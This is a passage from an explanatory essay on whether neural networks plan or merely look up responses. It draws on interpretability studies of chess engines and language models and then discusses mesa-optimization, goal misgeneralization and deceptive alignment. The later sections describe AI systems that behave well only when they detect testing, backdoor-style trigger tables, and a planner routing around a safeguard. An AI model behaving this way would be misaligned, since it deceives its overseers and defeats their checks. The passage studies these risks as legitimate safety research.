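Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of the network that chooses moves, without the search program. This part takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. It has 109 million weights and a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

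Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, but replaced its activations at one square with those from a run on a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid effects that simple rules of thumb could explain. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. They left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious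 reasons. The most sensitive of the remaining squares had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection had an effect at least as large as a cut from 50% to 18%. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

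These results meet the first two criteria on difficult puzzles, but the network might instead be recognizing a familiar pattern in which a knight can be sacrificed on g6 and a rook can reach h4. Because that pattern involves h4, a probe could read the square and patching it would affect the output, even if the network never computed what the rook would do there.

Another experiment makes this less likely. Some attention heads follow the way one type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information away from its landing square, which should prevent the network from computing what the piece could do next. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use general machinery to work out the consequences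 of a future move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh. The same head in layer 12 carries information back from both the third and fifth moves, as one might expect of a general procedure. But its role depends heavily on which moves land on the same square and on whether checkmate is near, which looks more like a set of specialized rules. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

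Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested whether the network compares lines of play. Cruz did, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This doesn't require a separate comparison mechanism, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that counts against one move favours the other. But each first move's score does depend on a later move in its own line, which is evidence that the network compares moves by their predicted outcomes, though only between two lines in selected positions.

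### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can look ahead successfully and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised late 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied the final output stage of Leela's network to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct solution but the network's final choice was wrong. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

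They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that the network solved. In one example, blocking the connection in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore affected the output, but not enough to determine the choice.

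Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions. They changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Many puzzles reward sacrifices, so the change may not improve play in ordinary games. But the results show that a network can contain a working search even when other computation determines its move.

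Leela's network makes only one pass per position, so researchers can't give it thinking steps as they can with a DRC. The nearest equivalent is to let earlier layers choose the moves. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped after layer 10 had a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network. The later layers clearly improve play, but they would also do so in a network that only recognizes increasingly complex patterns.

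### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks with up to 270 million weights to predict the estimates of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion moves, covering every legal move on about 530 million boards. To choose a move, the program uses a trained network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

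The network's rating in fast games on Lichess was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same time limit it had when producing the estimates.

The network can't be relying on a plain table of training positions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. A program that had only stored the training positions would fail on nearly all the puzzles. The network does have room for such a table, since listing the best move on each training board, at about five bits each, would take 2.7 billion bits, and its 270 million 32-bit weights hold 8.6 billion.

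The result also shows that very strong play doesn't require a search program running alongside the network. The one small exception was that when the five best moves all scored above 99%, the program let Stockfish choose among them. Without this, the network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because several moves had the top score and it could switch aimlessly between different ways to win. Unlike a planner that kept track of the distance, a similar program on the ring could wander for a long time before reaching cell 0, because cell 0 is always reachable and so every cell would score 100%.

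Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the network's activations, so their work leaves open whether it searches internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes their work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Stockfish searched to produce the estimates, just as a planner can search to fill in the ring's table, but the network could have learned to copy them using a short internal search, a huge set of patterns, or both. Guez and colleagues had raised this problem in 2019, when they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

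The only hint about the network's internal workings comes from tests on smaller networks that varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles, respectively. Ruoss and colleagues note that more layers could allow more steps of an internal search. The extra layers could equally help a network combine simple patterns into complex ones.

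### Where the networks lie between table and planner

| System | Represents plans | Plans cause moves | Compares outcomes | More computation helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's lookup table | no | no | no | no |
| Ring's planner | yes | yes | yes | until it finds a route |
| Sokoban DRC(3,3) | yes | yes | partly, through competing paths | yes |
| Leela's network | yes, in hard puzzles | yes, but other processes can override them | some evidence | later layers play better |
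| Ruoss and colleagues' network | not tested | not tested | scores all moves, by unknown means | more layers help, up to a point |

The Sokoban network is close to the planner end of the range. It has a partial model of what pushes do, builds several paths, discards blocked ones and acts on one that remains. It differs from a textbook planner mainly in having no separate map, search routine or scoring rule, because the same weights do much of all three jobs.

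Leela's network is closer to midway between a lookup table and a planner. It looks a few moves ahead in difficult positions, but it also relies on learned preferences, which sometimes determine its move even when they are wrong. The experiments used puzzles chosen to require look-ahead, so they don't show how much look-ahead contributes in ordinary positions.

Ruoss and colleagues' network is not a plain lookup table, but nobody can tell from its playing strength where it falls between a table and a planner. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead. Researchers could try to test this with activation patching, because the weights of Ruoss and colleagues' network are public and its input lists each square of the board separately.

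## Plans and stored responses in language models

Each of these networks plays a single game. A language model is harder to place between a lookup table and a planner, because it learns from many kinds of text and there are far more possible prompts than any table could list. It can also write intermediate steps and read them before it acts. If it plans, the plan could be in its activations, in the text it writes or in both.

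### Finding a way through a grid of symbols

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, a task much like the ring. The model received a grid of symbols marking its position, the goal and all the walls. It wrote its reasoning, chose one of four moves and received the updated grid.

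Across the 300 grids, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% in mazes without loops. A program can get a perfect score on an open grid without planning, just by comparing its row and column with the goal's. The mazes are a better test of planning because the route to the goal often leads away from it at first.

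The researchers also reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. This result is evidence against memorized routes, because a table of moves for the original grids would have failed on the rotated ones. But a rule such as "head for the goal and go round any walls" works equally well in every orientation, so the result isn't evidence of search.

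Some further grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Like the lever-pressing of heavily trained rats, the behaviour continues after it has stopped being useful. It also makes the success with the door harder to interpret, since a stored tendency to collect keys would have helped there too.

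To look for a map, the researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Each probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what the cell contained. A probe made from a small neural network was right for about 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%.

Arghal and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but their linear probe couldn't have located the goal however the model stored it. The probe adds one contribution from the activations to another from the coordinates, so its score for "goal" ranks the cells in the same order whatever grid the model is given.

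The better probe recovered a map that placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average but missed many walls. The researchers used this map to test whether the model's mistakes fit its apparent internal representation of the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map.

This figure needs a comparison with chance. On an open grid with the goal off to one diagonal, two of the four moves are optimal, so a mistaken move would be optimal on an arbitrary wrong map about half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal, and there the figure was 37.4%. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were right on the decoded map and about 87% were right on the real grid. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, one would expect more of its moves to be right on that map than on the real grid. The model's internal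 map may be more accurate than the one the probe decoded, or the model may read the grid directly from the prompt when it needs to.

Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. The higher figure is weak evidence of planning, because the model's next move is almost fixed by then. Before the reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes often continue in one direction for several cells.

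Finally, the researchers tested whether the model used any of this information. They took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Replacing a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing every layer at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Neither edit isolates a plan, because the first amounts to showing the model a different grid and the second to overwriting its answer.

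The model therefore has a coarse map and some information about the route ahead, but no evidence yet shows that it compares routes in its activations. It wrote out its reasoning before every move, so it could have compared routes in that text instead.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry provides better evidence that a language model can hold a plan and act on it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised this line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word.

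To find out, the researchers approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, so that the line led to "habit". The researchers also activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often after wording that suited it, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

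A single edit at the line break changed words that came much later, as one would expect if the model was working towards a chosen ending. The model also had two candidate endings active at once. But the experiments don't show that it predicted what sort of line each candidate would produce and chose the better one, as the ring's planner does with routes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

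Other researchers have since looked for planning in models with public weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also causes the model to prepare for that word. Being able to read a future word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning, since a program that prints the even numbers in order is easy to predict but doesn't plan.

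The simplest test of preparation is a choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Amplifying the features for the coming word made models that had got it wrong choose "an" much more often. In a similar test, smaller models correctly calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

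Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. The models usually began the second line with little planning, then took the rhyme from the end of the first line as they neared the end of the second. Edits could change the rhyme the larger models used, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models and reached a conclusion more favourable to planning. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must already have been leading towards it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights.

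A difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen, unlike Maar and colleagues, were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they tested whether the altered line suited it. This could have hidden any help the line itself gave.

The two studies also do not establish where the plan is. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) found that, in the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that needed a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept using the last word of the first line. A model that can use this word when it produces the rhyme does not need to store a rhyme in advance, so editing the word may change only the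 information available to the model at that point.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally presented results from two small models as a replication of the finding in Claude. In a revised version, Jacopin notes that edits at the line break have no effect in these models. The edits that worked were at the last token before the rhyming word, where editing is much closer to overwriting an entry in the ring's table.

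### Language models as lookup tables

Lindsey and colleagues also found stored responses in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other retrieves the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, which together give 95. The second path depends on "lookup table" features. The model uses the same features to predict the next entry in a table of astronomical measurements or the year of a journal volume, so the stored response is quite unlike an entry for one particular prompt.

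Some writers nevertheless think "lookup table" is a good description of language models as a whole. Tom Cunningham states a simple version of this view in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft. He proposes that a model can do a task if it has trained on similar enough tasks, and fails otherwise. A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's failures better than a person's. His example is "chmess", chess with altered rules. He expects a typical person to be slightly worse at chmess than at chess, and a typical language model to be far worse.

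Under this theory, a model can succeed at a rare task if the task breaks down into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is familiar. Cunningham uses the same idea to explain why models tend to fail at software tasks that take people a long time, though he has marked this passage for correction. If each step of a task has a 99% chance of being familiar, a 100-step task has only a 37% chance of being familiar throughout. He also notes that a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others, and suggests this is because all the developers train on similar data.

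Neither observation favours the theory much over its rivals. A planner with a 1% chance of error at each step would show the same decline on long tasks, and differences in general ability would also make results on different benchmarks move together. Altering the rules is a better test, for the same reason that closing a passage is a better test on the ring.

An experiment that Arghal and colleagues abandoned gives some support to Cunningham. When they hid the distant parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also retraced its steps needlessly. The researchers suspect that the models had not been trained on similar problems. But without an independent measure of similarity, anyone can explain a success or failure by calling the task familiar or unfamiliar.

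Breaking a task into familiar steps is also closer to planning than the name of the theory suggests. The ring's planner mostly looks up entries in its map, in an order that depends on what it has found so far. If a language model can choose which familiar steps to combine by predicting where they lead, it is planning, however ordinary each step may be.

A more detailed proposal from March 2026 compares a language model to a giant table whose entries are short computations, or circuits, instead of fixed answers. The network stores an enormous number of these circuits on top of one another, then selects the relevant ones for each token and chains them together. The proposal was an attempt to explain how models had become so capable without turning into relentless optimizers. The evidence was mostly informal. Models seemed to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details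 of each failure, and their misbehavior seemed opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

The proposal relies partly on the limited capacity of a written token, which carries only about ten bits. That seems too little to pass the state of a complicated search from one step to the next. Critics replied that human short-term memory is also very limited, and that the network processes each token using its internal states at earlier tokens as well as the text. Those states can carry much more information than the text. Gemma-3-27B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 262,000, so a token can carry at most 18 bits. But the network has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each, so each token's internal states contain about 333,000 numbers that can affect how later tokens are processed.

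Another objection was that short circuits can be combined into almost any program, so simple parts are little evidence that the whole is simple. *Against LLM reductionism* makes a similar point about calling models "just" lookup tables, which suggests rote memory even though experiments indicate that models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. The circuits proposal also left open, as its author acknowledged, what happens when a model reasons at length in writing, where chains of circuits can grow longest.

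### Search on paper

Suppose the ring's planner kept its list of routes on paper instead of in memory. Its search from cell 2 would take six lines, one for each map lookup, and the last would record that moving down twice leads to cell 0. A program that kept nothing in memory between lines could still finish the search by rereading the page. The program and the paper together would carry out a search, even though no single step would involve one.

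Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write at length before they answer, can work in this way. In a transformer, what one layer computes at an earlier token can reach only higher layers at later tokens, so a chain of computation that stays inside the network can have no more steps than the network has layers. Writing a token and reading it back lets the chain continue from the first layer. A system that writes out its steps may therefore be able to search deeply even if its network can't do so in its activations alone.

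An ordinary program can also do the searching. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes next steps in its reasoning and an evaluation step estimates how promising each partial solution is. A standard procedure, such as breadth-first search, then selects which partial solutions to extend. An investigator who examined only the network's weights would not find the search procedure, because it is in the surrounding code.

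Some networks avoid the limit on depth without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly before they answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies one such model with 3.5 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, its early passes spread probability over several answers, and later passes usually settled on one. In 32% of cases the model switched from one leading answer to another, which improved accuracy by 34%. When the researchers made the wrong answers easier to dismiss, the model explored for about half as long. Switching answers involves comparing alternatives, but it is not the same as predicting what an action would lead to.

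### Does the written search decide the move?

A model could write out a search and then choose its action in some other way. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), using four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They collected 9,696 pieces of written reasoning from 14 models and used another model to turn each one into a tree of the moves and replies it mentioned.

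Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often at a higher reasoning setting with the same weights, so the extra writing helped. The benefit came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers had accounted for the number of first moves, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

They then compared two ways of predicting each model's choice from its tree. The full-tree method scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. The myopic method scores only the position immediately after each first move. The myopic method predicted better for every model they analysed. When only one method was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. Deleting selected paragraphs of the reasoning also indicated that the shallow parts of the tree mattered most.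 Earlier research on people playing the same game found the opposite.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the full-tree method. Written reasoning often mentions only a few of the opponent's replies, and working backwards from an incomplete list can give misleading values. Still, the results suggest that much of the deep search in the text had little influence on the move. Scoring the position after each possible move is still a limited kind of planning, because it compares predicted outcomes. On the ring, a program that looked one step ahead would find the goal from cells 1 and 4, but in cells 2 and 3 it would need another way to judge which neighbour was better.

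In other tasks, the decision seems to come before the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, in response to two sets of requests. The paper measured each probe by the chance that it gave a higher score to a case where the model called a tool than to one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the model had written any reasoning, this chance was above 0.9 for both models on both sets.

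They then added a pattern to the activations that pushed the model towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. The reasoning often justified the new decision. For example, a model whose only tool was a volume control originally responded that it could not play the song "Baby Shark". With the pattern added, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100.

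These results don't show that the reasoning has no effect on the decision. Whether a suitable tool exists is often obvious from the request, so the probe may have detected an easy judgement that further reasoning would confirm. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept the edit in place while the model was reasoning, so the edit could have changed the decision by changing the reasoning.

Independent evidence suggests that written reasoning can be incomplete or partly redundant. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it only 25% to 39% of the time. It also cites work that locates a point in the reasoning after which the remaining steps no longer affect the answer. If there is such a point, the steps before it may still matter.

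*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that has to decide whether to intervene in a conversation, and its decision does seem to form as it writes. A probe trained on the model's activations before the reasoning scored 0.66 on the same scale, barely better than the 0.63 for a probe that used only the text of the conversation. The decision became much easier to read towards the end of the reasoning. For a version that answers directly, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.62 for a probe that used only the text.

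## Does the difference matter for safety?

Establishing whether a network searches takes a lot of work, and a developer might reasonably ask whether the answer is worth having. If the ring's table and planner make the same moves on every input they will ever receive, they do the same good or harm. The distinction can matter for safety only if someone can't foresee all the inputs or wants to do more with the system than run it. Both conditions hold for nearly every AI system in wide use. Researchers still disagree about how much search matters, and much of the disagreement stems from a definition.

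### Why a mesa-optimizer has to search

Training a network is itself a kind of search. The training algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, adjusts the network's weights to improve its score on a measure the developers chose, the base objective. If the trained network also searches internally for outputs that score high on an objective represented inside it, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and that objective the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, so it may differ from the base objective in ways that appear only in new situations. The inner alignment problem is the problem of making the two objectives agree.

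Hubinger and colleagues require search in their definition partly because judging by behaviour alone would let us attribute an objective to anything. We could say that a bottle cap maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that predicts nothing. If a system computes its actions from a stored objective, however, that objective should also explain what the system does in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that this is an assumption. They worry about a system that pushes coherently towards something unsafe, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

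They also wanted to predict when training would produce such systems, and they offer a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it faces. The optimization applied to each situation is therefore

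(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. With five situations, the total for each is 200 − 3x, so it is best to use no search. With 100 situations, it is 10 + 0.8x, so it is best to put everything into search, which gives each situation 50 bits instead of 10. Search becomes the better choice above 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They add that a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer, and that penalizing slow programs should discourage search.

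*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the related argument that training favours search because a search program is shorter than the policy it replaces. Search uses computing time and memory that could have gone into running a better policy, and the post argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to compensate. Training can still produce something close to search, as it did in the Sokoban network, which learned to build and compare paths without any built-in search. But one network trained on puzzles that reward planning can't show how often this happens elsewhere. According to the post, training could also produce goal-directed behaviour without search, and critics of the definition think this possibility deserves as much attention as search does.

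### Going wrong without searching

In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett (2020) imagines a program that learns to land a spacecraft on the moon. The landing pad is the ground between two flags, but in training it is also always red. The program might learn three rules. When red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. When red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and when red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the program will steer the craft competently into the crater.

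This program is a lookup table with three entries. Barnett argues that far more capable systems could have the same form, with an outer loop that recognizes a situation and calls a suitable subroutine, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of the subroutines might search, but the failure could still come from the outer loop misclassifying the situation rather than from a search with the wrong objective.

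Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that this sounded like optimization with an objective that depends on the case. He thought researchers could read such an objective fairly easily. He also thought, though he was uncertain, that a system would need optimization for its abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that anyone can invent an objective for any program, even a calculator, after the fact without learning anything about how it works.

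The lander example shows that harmful generalization doesn't require search. An investigator who looked only for a search process with a bad objective would find nothing wrong with the lander. But the example doesn't refute Hubinger's point about serious risk, because the more capable version of the lander relies on subroutines that search.

Barnett had also objected that humans might not count as mesa-optimizers, because the brain presumably has no part that explicitly encodes an objective for the rest to maximize. This is awkward for Hubinger and colleagues, whose main example of mesa-optimization is evolution producing humans. In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one participant proposed using Dennett's intentional stance instead, so that a network could have the wrong goal whether or not it performed search.

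The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to the definition for a similar reason in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many candidates and score each before choosing one. A control process, such as a thermostat, can only steer a single course of events as it unfolds. Demski thinks both should be called "optimization", while Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word for selection.

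In 2020 Demski applied this distinction to trained networks. Demski's later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a mesa-searcher as a system that runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to help it achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, including one that has memorized what works. If training had produced the ring's two programs, both would be mesa-controllers and only the planner would be a mesa-searcher. Richard Ngo pointed out that "mesa-controller" seems to cover every highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that only tries to answer the current question, but had no exact definition of short-sightedness.

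Demski argues that if a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning. Demski also describes a continuum from brute-force search through heuristic search, iterative methods such as binary search, direct calculation and decision trees to lookup tables, and sees no need to decide where search ends, because a system anywhere on this continuum could cause the same harm. This is right for systems that are equally effective, but two systems that perform equally well in training can differ greatly in effectiveness afterwards.

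### What search adds to a wrong goal

Suppose a designer wants programs that go to cell 0 and, throughout training, happens to paint that cell red. Three programs could result:

- the original four-entry table, which responds only to the number of the current cell;
- a two-entry colour table, which steps in whichever direction red is nearer on the open ring;
- a planner that marks the red cell as its goal and has an accurate map.

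All three programs make the same moves in training. The designer then paints cell 3 red instead of cell 0, although the programs should never enter cell 3, and runs each program from cells 0, 1, 2 and 4. Runs no longer end at cell 0. In a second test, the designer also tries to protect cell 3 by closing the passage between cells 2 and 3, and updates the planner's map.

| Program | Reaches cell 3, all passages open | Reaches cell 3, passage closed |
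|---|---|---|
| Four-entry table | 0 of 4 starts | 0 of 4 starts |
| Colour table | 4 of 4 starts | 2 of 4 starts |
| Planner | 4 of 4 starts | 4 of 4 starts |

On the open ring, the colour table pursues the wrong goal as reliably as the planner does. The four-entry table is harmless because it ignores the paint. Once the passage is closed, the colour table walks into the wall from cells 1 and 2, while the planner goes round the other way. So the wrong goal can arise without search, but search let the planner get around the safeguard of closing the passage. A larger colour table could also get round the wall if it had the right entry for every closure, but training or a programmer would have had to supply those entries.

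Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on this kind of failure in 2022. They called it goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often went past it and still avoided the obstacles on their way to the end. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Agents trained on a maze game with the cheese always in the top right corner learned to head for that corner.

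Langosco and colleagues defined this failure by behaviour, using Orseau and colleagues' method. A policy fails in this way if it earns little reward in the new situation while the agent explanation still predicts its actions better than the device explanation. Their results therefore show that the networks competently pursued the wrong goal, but not that they searched for ways to reach it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) broadened the definition so that it requires neither reinforcement learning nor the internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues assume. In one of its examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learns in training to follow a partner that visits them in that order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points. The rule "follow the partner" would produce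 this behaviour without any search.

A wrong goal is more worrying than a collection of unrelated mistakes because the mistakes it causes all lead towards the same outcome. Demski notes that if a system learns one harmful behaviour by accident, there is little reason to expect it to learn others that serve the same end, unless its knowledge is organized around an explicitly represented goal. On the ring, two random errors in the four-entry table would usually make the program wander or get stuck, while one wrong goal marker sends the planner to the wrong cell wherever it starts. This is a good reason to care about what is inside a system, but it concerns whether the system represents a goal, not whether it searches.

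### Predicting behaviour outside the tests

To predict what the three programs would do after the repainting, an observer had to know whether each responded to cell numbers or to colour. Knowing which one was the planner would not have helped, because the planner and the colour table went to the same place. It does help when the passage closes, because the planner is the one that will find another way round. For prediction, the distinction is mostly a proxy for more specific facts about which inputs a system responds to, what it is aiming at and how well it copes with obstacles.

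Knowing that a system plans can also mislead someone predicting what it will do. Leela's chess network sometimes looks ahead to a winning sacrifice and then plays a quiet move. In those cases, someone who correctly reported that the network looks ahead would still have predicted the wrong move.

The difference between a lookup table and a planner matters for safety when someone has the complete table. A designer can check four entries, or even 640, one by one, and so learn everything the program will do on those inputs. Nobody can check a large trained network this way, which is why even Shimi's behavioural approach relied on knowledge of internals.

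### Whether good behaviour will last

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well during training because it is in training. As Demski summarizes Hubinger's account, such a system has an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that it is being trained, and cooperates to preserve that objective. A developer who saw only the training results would think the system was safe.

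A table can also behave well only in tests. Suppose the ring has a sign that reads "test" or "live". An eight-entry table could send the system to cell 0 when the sign reads "test" and to cell 3 when it reads "live". Someone could produce such a table deliberately by adding training examples that link a trigger to a bad action. A developer needs to know whether the system's actions depend on signs that it is being tested, which can be true of a table and false of a planner.

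Search matters more for explaining how such behaviour could arise when nobody intended it. Something has to produce the table's "live" entries, and ordinary training wouldn't reward going to cell 3. A planner that had learned how training works might pass a test because it predicted that failing would lead the developers to change its goal. It could do this without ever having seen an example of deception. Demski thinks even this may not require search in the narrow sense, as long as the system stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and can combine the two.

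Some direct evidence on this question comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for translating a network's activations into text. The method trains pairs of language models. One model describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations.

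When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 with this method before its release, they found cases where the model's activations indicated that it recognized it was being evaluated, although it hadn't written so. Other methods supported the finding. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently outside it, but developers have a reason to check whether it does, and they can check without first deciding whether the model plans.

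### Changing the goal instead of the behaviour

If a system's goal is stored in one place, an engineer might be able to replace it. John Wentworth suggested this in 2022 and called it "retargeting the search". Researchers would find the general search process inside a trained network and the network's own representation of something people want, such as following their instructions as intended. They would then connect the two so that the search worked towards that target.

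The ring shows why the idea is attractive. An engineer who wants to redirect the four-entry table to cell 2 has to reverse three entries and add one for cell 0. Redirecting the planner only requires moving one marker, provided that its map includes the moves out of cell 0. The planner will also pursue the new goal on altered rings that nobody has tested.

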